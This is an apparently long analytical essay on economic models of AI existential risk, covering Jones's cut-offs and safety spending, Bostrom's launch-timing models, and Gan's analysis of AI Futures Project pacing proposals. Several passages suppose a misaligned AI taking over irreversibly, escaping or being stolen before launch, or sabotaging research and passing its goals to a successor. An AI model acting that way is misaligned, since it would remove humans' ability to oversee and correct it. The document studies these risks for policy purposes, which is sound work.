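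The option to wait also changes how to read Jones's cut-offs, which compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. With a γ of 2, 10 percent growth and halved mortality, the cut-off is 29 percent, so adopting an AI with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would be better than never adopting it. But waiting ten years would be better still if research could bring the risk below about 17 percent in that time. The launch model's faster rate of research, 10 percent a year, would be more than enough. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option to wait, and says his calculation applies once further delay can no longer reduce the risk.

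### Spending money on safety

A society can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build AI and calculates how much the United States should spend to reduce the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger would arrive within the next two decades, this would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP every year, provided the money removed the whole risk.

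Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He does not claim this was the right amount, and he notes that the pandemic was short. The comparison suggests that large sacrifices to avoid a small risk of death are politically possible, at least when the danger is visible and people are already dying. It is weaker evidence about a risk that many voters may not believe in.

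To allow for wasted money, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each extra dollar does less than the one before. In his baseline, a 1 percent risk arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk.

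It is also possible for the best amount to be zero. In an approximation of the model, that happens when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product is 0.3 and the United States should spend nothing.

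Jones then ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk from a range of 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 99 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years, with all values in each range equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent. When he raised the top of the initial risk range to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

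Running many simulations does not test whether the ranges are right. The effectiveness of spending is especially uncertain. In the March 2025 paper, Jones's quick estimate of 1.8 percent of GDP assumed a 1 percent risk and that each 1 percent increase in spending would cut that risk by 0.01 percent of its level. In his July 2025 slides, he reached the same 1.8 percent with a risk one-tenth as large and spending ten times as effective. The slides also list the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. Even so, he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount was far above current spending and probably at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

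The same method can test whether slowing down is worthwhile. In Jones's paper, the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption. Suppose a slowdown reduced everyone's consumption by 5 percent for ten years, a total loss of half a year's consumption. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points. This leaves out deaths caused by the later arrival of new medicines, which could easily be the larger loss.

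### From small risks to the death of everyone

All these results rest on how people value small risks to themselves. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, since she may not have the money. With γ at 2 and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, she would give up at most 64 percent of one year's consumption, or about $36,000, to avoid the larger risk. If she could spread the payments over ten years, she would pay about $85,000. Jones's full spending model accounts for this limit because each further cut in consumption hurts more. The $100,000 figure does not, so it is a better rough guide to spending over a decade than in a single year.

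The problem is more serious when somebody else imposes the risk. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, no amount of money compensates a person for a one-time risk of death above one in seven (about 14 percent), because even infinite wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7. At $10 million a life, simple multiplication would instead put the compensation for a 15 percent risk at $1.5 million.

A forum post, *the value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, objects that governments use the figure only in particular settings, and inconsistently even there. That is a good reason to test a range of values. Halving the value of a life raises Jones's cut-off for 10 percent growth at a γ of 2 from 4.9 to about 8.7 percent, and doubling it lowers the cut-off to about 2.6 percent. The cut-off changes a good deal, but much less than it does when mortality changes or utility becomes logarithmic.

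A catastrophe that kills many people does damage that individual deaths do not. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption to combine them with economic losses. They estimate that people would give up 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because of the risk of an economic contraction. Unlike a pandemic, extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild.

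Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of death and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. Jones concedes that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. In his first model, with a 1 percent annual hazard, the planner should never switch the AI on if extinction is more than about 1.7 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive added together. This holds even with logarithmic utility, under which the planner would otherwise run the AI for forty years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

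Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, discussed this difficulty in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He said that economists' standard tools suit marginal changes and risks they can price, but are harder to apply when nobody knows the probabilities. He still thought that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to assess the scale of the loss. The factor of 1.7 supports both points, since the calculation cannot establish how bad extinction is but does show how bad it must be to change the decision.

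### Future generations and discounting

Extinction is especially bad in large part because it would prevent future people from being born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that giving these people full weight would require governments to reduce existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, a policy democracies cannot accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies action to prevent catastrophes. Jones's baseline for safety spending also leaves out future people. When he adds a future population the size of today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American, the best level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

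Economists usually give future people less weight by discounting. At 1 percent a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 37 percent as much as welfare today, and welfare in five hundred years for less than 1 percent. In Jones's first model, the discount rate cancels out because the gains and losses both last forever. In the second model, the discount rate matters a great deal. If γ is 2, AI brings infinite consumption and mortality stays the same, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and the acceptable risk falls to zero as the weight on the future increases further. This agrees with Bostrom's argument that safety matters more than speed.

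If AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The model's birth rate is fixed, so when fewer people die the population grows faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts gives enormous weight to the additional people. Jones checked this with a simpler example in which the number of births each year stays constant. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and the planner would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve that.

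That number also depends on population growth. If limited resources kept the total population constant, people who lived twice as long would need to have half as many children. The total number of years lived would not change, so a planner who cared only about that total would accept no risk for longer lives. People alive today would accept some risk, because they would get the extra years. Jones's equations describe these people when births are left out. If they discount their own futures by 1 percent a year, they would still accept a 29 percent risk of extinction in exchange for halved mortality and 10 percent economic growth.

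## Theory: whether people now alive gain from an early launch

Jones's planner accepts far more risk for longer lives than for higher consumption. Bostrom bases his whole 2026 analysis on longer lives, taking the person-affecting view and asking which launch date would give people now alive the most and best years of life. A launch here means deploying a superintelligence at full scale, and a failed launch kills everyone at once. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation or whether AI systems have moral status.

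### Launching now or never

The simplest version allows two choices: launch immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

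(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Better lives raise both limits. If a year of life after the launch is worth two years now, they become 98.6 and 67 percent.

One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that this reasoning equates a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97 percent of people. A footnote in the paper does let the risk stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 percent of humanity would be worthwhile if the remaining 3 percent lived for slightly more than 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find that monstrous, and that a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because after the killing, the remaining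 3 percent could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't explain why extinction should count for no more than the individual deaths, as it also does in his later models.

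The 97 percent limit also assumes that nobody will live much longer without superintelligence. If there were a 20 percent chance that ordinary medicine would give the average person now alive the same 1,400 years, the limit would fall to 78 percent. At a 50 percent chance, it would fall to 49 percent. Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates this chance. He does examine what would happen if mortality fell, and he agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer delay. He thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years. But he notes that progress on longevity has been slow, clinical trials take years, and few people have signed up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival.

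The model counts a failed launch as zero further years of life. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the tolerable probability of misalignment further. A reader countered that survivors might be trapped in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If half of all failures left people with 1,400 years of life, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the limit on that probability would fall from 97 percent to about 65 percent.

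### How long to wait for safer AI

The next version works like the launch model, with ordinary deaths in place of background catastrophes. Let m0 be the death rate before the launch (2.5 percent a year) and m1 the rate after a successful launch, while s is again the rate at which AI risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + s).

The table gives some of the delays Bostrom calculates. His paper lists 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, but a reader found that his formula gives 31.4 years.

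| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

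An early launch is favoured when progress in reducing the risk is either very slow or very fast. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point of risk, while 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it drops from 50 to about 1 percent in 1.7 years, and waiting longer removes little more. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is slow, but still fast enough for the reduction in risk to outweigh the deaths during the wait.

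A launch after a short delay can still be dangerous. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

The constant death rate makes short delays look deadlier than they are. A rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the correct average lifetime, but most people die old. About 8.2 billion people are alive and 170,000 die each day, so roughly 0.76 percent die each year. At that rate, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is about eleven years instead of eight months. The best delay would actually be slightly shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate used in the model for people after a successful launch, and would face less than a 1 percent chance of dying during a ten-year wait.

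### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Discounting can move the launch date in either direction. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years today and the 40-year one about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, which cuts the 97 percent limit to 44 percent. Discounting also makes waiting more attractive, because people would gain less from a launch but still risk losing their next few decades.

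If life after the launch is also much better, discounting adds a reason to launch earlier, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. For a 50 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years when life is no better after the launch. When life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

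The slower safety research is, the more life must improve for discounting to bring the launch forward rather than delay it. In Bostrom's formula, the turning point is a quality ratio of 1 + (m0 − m1)/s. Life must become more than about 1.2 times as good if AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, and more than about 3.4 times as good if it falls by 1 percent a year.

In the early versions, 1,400 years are also exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore lets each extra year count for less than the one before. In his main setting, the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74, an exponent he takes from studies of how people value length of life. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, with a 3 percent discount rate and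 life twice as good after the launch, this change lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The risk at launch is then about 21 percent.

He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. But the exponent describes somebody quite bold, who would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. Without discounting, such a person would accept a 93 percent risk to gain 1,400 years of life. Someone who would accept no more than a 10 percent risk to double their lifespan would, on a curve of the same form, accept about 42 percent for the 1,400 years. We can't learn from studies of ordinary lifespans which curve holds over 1,400 years, because nobody has had to make that choice.

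### Why the old, the sick and the poor may want to hurry

The best launch date varies widely between people, which an average does not show. In Bostrom's basic formula, with a 50 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is in about four months for someone with ten years to live and in about thirteen years for someone with sixty. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

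Many ethicists think society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and may not live to see a later, safer one. He thinks the interests of people in poor countries also favour an earlier launch, because they have fewer years left on average despite being younger.

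The conclusion depends partly on what makes someone badly off. If the worst-off are those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young deserve priority, and they benefit from waiting. Bostrom tests this idea by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, but there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

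He discusses at greater length what he calls the full cup view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On that view, the best launch date would be significantly later, since the young could lose a normal lifespan and the old would have little to gain. He replies that extra years seem unappealing now because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

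The argument from priority assumes that the worst-off would receive the treatments. Another reader suggested that only billionaires might. If just 1 percent of people had 1,400 years left and everyone else still had 40, average remaining life expectancy would be about 54 years, and the 97 percent limit would fall to 25 percent. Any risk would shorten the expected lives of the excluded 99 percent unless the launch helped them in some other way. Bostrom acknowledges that some groups may benefit more than others but treats the question as outside the paper's scope.

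People also care about one another, so a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and theorize about later ones. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

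His multiphase model separates the years before AGI becomes available from any deliberate pause before full deployment. During the pause, risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that. These rates cut the risk by about 30 percent in less than four months and by nearly half in 1.3 years.

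If AGI were available today, with the 5 percent rate in the middle years, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. An initial risk of 50 percent would fall to about 26 percent by launch. The same three pause lengths appear in many of Bostrom's scenarios because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. The model supports a brief pause mainly because he assumes a brief burst of progress, and he has no data on how long the burst would last. The conditions under which a pause lowers risk need a more formal test, especially if the research may achieve nothing.

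Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also shorten the years before AGI. He sums up the resulting advice, to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launch, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI would normally arrive in ten years, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until then. The best plan is to reach AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. Humanity then launches after 1.3 years at a risk of about 26 percent, instead of after 11.3 years at about 16 percent.

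This result depends heavily on how many people now alive would die during those ten years. In the model, about 22 percent would. At current death rates the figure would be about 8 percent, which is less than the ten-point reduction in risk. The case for hurrying would then rest mainly on people's impatience for a better life.

The model also assumes that all the danger from AI comes at the moment of launch, so a system still being tested cannot cause a catastrophe. If such a system could escape or be stolen, building it early would put people at risk before the pause had made it any safer.

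Mortality might change as AGI approaches. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be an increase, since AI could help people make biological weapons or could destabilise politics. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under 7 months. If the death rate fell at once to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent, it would grow to about 15 years.

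A pause of fixed length also ignores what researchers will learn about the system's danger as they work on it. In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk and considers seven values from 1 to 99 percent equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

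Testing always raises expected value in this version, but it can also raise the launch risk. With AGI available now and the 5 percent rate in the middle years, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cut the average launch risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. With the 10 percent rate, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

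### How a pause can go wrong

Everything so far assumes that someone can simply choose the launch date. In practice nobody controls it, and Bostrom lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do more harm than good:

- The pause comes too early, and people refuse another one when it would help.
- Badly designed rules add bureaucracy and slow useful applications without reducing the real risks.
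- Development continues in secret, or moves to less careful companies and less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts the work to the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of a coup.
- Governments ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies competition between countries.
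- Some countries cheat on an international agreement, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict.
- The pause causes a recession, and people start to see the world as a fight over limited resources.
- People remain exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could reduce.
- Governments build a system of control to enforce the pause, and society becomes more totalitarian.
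- Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends, or becomes cheap enough to run on home computers.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, and polarisation makes sensible policy harder.
- AI companies unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

He suggests that the last could happen without anyone planning it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

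One reader objected that many of these points describe failed pauses. The reader argued that a successful pause would also halt work on algorithms, for example, and would end when the world agreed that AI was safe enough. The objection is a fair answer to someone who rejects all pauses, but governments have to choose among the pauses they can bring about. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so they can't be entered into his model. He concedes that even an unsuccessful campaign might do some good, for instance by attracting money for safety research.

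The danger of a pause depends on who imposes it. Bostrom is most favourable to a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy, military control and continuing after it has served its purpose. A worldwide ban could stop work from moving abroad, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, he thinks they might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

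### Future people, preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects to Bostrom counting only people alive today. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, though he says in the online version that it might never get done. Häggström considers the disclaimer inadequate. He thinks policymakers may read Bostrom's paper as a case for speed, and he holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half first.

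Bostrom told other critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He argued that governments come closer to acting on the person-affecting view than on the impersonal one, since they spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

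Even a little concern for future people changes the dates considerably. One reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer. With a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from about 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 to 6 percent. In every case the reader tested, the delay grew by at least four years. (Where research makes no progress, the extra wait achieves nothing.)

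The gap is wider on a fully impersonal view. With research at about the same speed and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best policy in the launch model is to wait until the risk falls to 1 percent.

Häggström's second objection is that the paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 percent, but he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom anticipates part of the objection, noting that people may misjudge their own interests or disagree about facts such as how dangerous AI is. Häggström considers it paternalistic to override people's stated wishes on those grounds, and he cannot accept doing so when everyone might die as a result. His objection is strongest against the assumption that people want very long lives.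 If most don't, the calculation should start nearer the 33 percent limit than the 97 percent one, and lower still for people who want no extra years.

Häggström's third objection is that building superintelligence requires people's informed consent, as he argued in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much. He asks for agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

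Bostrom's best reply comes from his answer to a similar complaint about the surgery analogy. The patient makes the final decision, but someone else can still analyse the odds to help them choose. In the same way, a calculation can inform a vote on superintelligence without replacing it. He also expects the decision to come from processes that are not fully legitimate, so he thinks it useful to know which way to nudge them. These points justify doing the analysis, but they don't entitle a developer to act on it.

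Consent is also harder to apply here than in surgery. A majority that votes to launch gambles with the lives of the minority, and a majority that votes to wait leaves some people to die who would have taken the risk. Readers of the paper disagreed about whether waiting wrongs those people. One compared a government that blocks AI-driven medicine to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another replied that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to cures that scientists haven't yet discovered. A launch needs consent on either view, but a long ban would need it only on the first.

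## Theory: when a pause lowers risk if safety research may be unproductive

Bostrom assumes in his models that safety research progresses at a known rate and that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe before its full launch. Gan drops both assumptions in his preprint. He includes the hazard from systems already in use, which a pause prolongs, and treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. A pause then lowers the total risk only if what researchers learn during it reduces risk by more than the extra exposure adds.

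### The proposals behind the numbers

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared in August 2026. The group's head is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In July it had called for the United States and China to pause frontier research together, as Semafor reported. The August proposals concern what the United States could do alone, and offer four options:

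- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. In the simplest version, companies must use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Compute floors, which require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish.
- A lag on the models used for AI research, so that companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
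- A cap on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors would estimate.

The project thinks the risk cap would be best if regulators could make it work, because it targets the danger directly. A company could meet the cap by switching to a safer but less efficient design, and could move faster when it had good evidence of safety. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are easier to check. Companies would have to publish the safety research because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capability research, and a company gains little from capability research it must share with competitors.

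To illustrate the cap, the project imagines a takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the risk falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40 percent risk is roughly 1 percent per company per month, or nearer 0.6 percent if spread over 30 months. The project calls this enormously high. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

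All these figures are judgments. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast the takeoff will be and how hard alignment is, and gives the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan likewise says his scenario shows what the project's judgments imply and is not an estimate. He notes that other forecasters put the risk of catastrophe much lower.

The one-year limit on delay is also a judgment. It is longer than China's estimated lag because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The project adds that American companies could lengthen their lead by slowing down while they improve security, since China would have less to steal.

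### What a month of waiting is worth

Suppose a developer pauses for one month and then follows exactly the path it would have followed anyway, a month late. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the monthly rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, and w the monthly operating hazard of the system that stays in use. The month of research removes about m × A of the hazard ahead, and the month of exposure adds about w. The pause therefore lowers the risk if

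m × A > w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, a 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and the first system's operating hazard is only about 0.002 a month. He sets m at 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The table applies the test at different points in the 18-month takeoff.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Hazard that a month of research removes (m × A) | Net saving |
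|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.106 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | 0.057 | −0.126 |

The saving turns negative at month 15.9. By then the system in use is already dangerous, and new knowledge has less remaining hazard to reduce. The change is abrupt because Gan assumes that AI speeds up its own development and that danger rises steeply with capability. Three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months.

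For a longer pause, the protection accumulates and also makes the waiting itself safer. After a pause of δ months, the total cumulative hazard is

A × e^(−mδ) + w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) ÷ m.

With a twelve-month pause at the start, this gives 0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. The 40 percent is an input, because Gan chose the value of m that makes a year's pause produce the project's figure. The project gave that figure for a risk cap, so treating the cap as a pause is Gan's assumption. When he says safety research has half the "fitted" productivity, he means half this value of m.

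The formula is more useful for other kinds of pause. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn from studying the systems they have deployed, and that the other half grows with the square root of computing power. If the capability share moves to safety during the pause, safety research gets eleven times as much computing power but progresses only 2.16 times as fast, and a year's pause leaves a 15 percent risk. If all the computing power serves customers instead, safety research progresses at half its normal speed, and the risk is about 57 percent.

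A pause at the very start would lower the risk even if safety research were only 2 percent as productive as Gan assumes, because the first system is so safe. A pause at month 15 would lower the risk only if research were nearly 60 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

### Whether to pause early or late

In Gan's basic scenario, the earliest pause is best. But the AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late in the takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and researchers can get help from more capable AI. Bostrom's case for reaching AGI quickly and then pausing depends on a similar belief that safety research is more productive when AI is more capable.

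Gan tests the disagreement by comparing year-long pauses that start at different times and move computing power from capabilities to safety. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, pausing immediately is still best. If half the value of early knowledge is lost as systems change, the best start is month 2.1, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. With both effects, the best start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Timing matters more in a slower takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the best start with both effects is around month 26, which leaves a 25 percent risk instead of 31 percent.

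So a later pause has some support, but only if early safety research both progresses more slowly and goes out of date. Waiting also carries political risks that Gan's calculation leaves out. The project warns that a government planning to start at a given milestone may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after more dangerous ones have passed. It is confident that strict pacing should start by the time AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether strict pacing would already be worthwhile.

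### When safety research teaches nothing

If safety research has no effect on hazard, slowing down adds operating hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Gan proves that any constant limit on capability research then makes the risk higher than at full speed, as long as operating hazard is not zero.

In the scenario, he sets the compute floors so that the full year of delay is used up. Capability research gets 7.7 percent of computing power instead of 50 percent, and the takeoff lasts 30 months. If safety research is useless, the risk rises by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent.

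The next table shows how the result changes with safety productivity. Each rule delays development by up to a year, and Gan adjusts the hazards so that the full-speed risk is always 75 percent. Each entry is the percentage-point change from that level. The pause begins at the start of the takeoff in the first column of results and at its best date in the others.

| Rule | No safety productivity | A quarter of the fitted value | Half | Fitted value |
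|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | +5.4 | −15.3 | −34.7 | −58.6 |
| Lag on models used for research | +16.8 | +12.1 | +6.4 | −6.8 |
| Year's pause, with capability computing moved to safety | −4.7 | −20.8 | −35.0 | −54.8 |

The floors still help when research is much weaker than Gan assumes. The lag does badly because it slows development most near the end, when capability would otherwise be rising fastest and the systems in use are most dangerous. This weakens one of the AI Futures Project's arguments for the lag, that it has the largest effect when takeoff is fast and therefore riskier. In Gan's scenario, that delay comes when each extra month adds the most risk. The lag might still help in a way Gan's model leaves out, because the project also expects it to postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals.

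### Computing power that builds up during a pause

In the table, a pause lowers risk even when research produces no new knowledge, because computing power keeps growing while the developer waits. This accumulation, called an overhang, speeds up development when the pause ends.

In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of computing power. After a year's pause at the start, the developer has four times as much computing power and at first does research twice as fast as it would have at the same level without the pause. The final system therefore arrives 5.2 months late instead of twelve. If safety research is useless, the pause adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard during the wait but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because the developer spends less time with each of the more dangerous systems. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises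 total hazard, because the system in use during the wait is more dangerous.

Most people who worry about an overhang expect fast catch-up to be dangerous. Gan gets the opposite result because he assumes that step hazard depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly (ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation). If ζ were 2, so that the monthly step hazard rose with the square of speed, the same pause would raise the risk by nearly three percentage points, to about 78 percent. The pause stops helping once ζ is above about 1.6. Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI, so we can't tell from the model whether an overhang is dangerous.

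Catching up after a pause also leaves researchers less time to learn. If safety research has its fitted productivity, a pause that moves capability computing to safety leaves a 20 percent risk when the developer then returns to using its usual 50 percent of computing power for capability research. The risk is 15 percent if the developer instead holds down its research speed after the pause. With four times the computing power, it needs only 12.5 percent of the total for capability research to follow its original path exactly a year late. A regulator can therefore prevent a rush only by continuing to limit research after the pause ends. The AI Futures Project worries most about long international pauses, because a collapsed agreement could release a very large amount of unused computing power at once.

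The size of the overhang also depends on whether computing power would keep growing during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that progress in AI brings in revenue, investment and talented researchers, so stopping progress might slow the growth of computing power. If growth stopped completely for the year, a pause that taught researchers nothing would raise the risk by about 0.7 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. Revenue from existing systems could sustain some growth, especially if the pause moved more computing power to customers.

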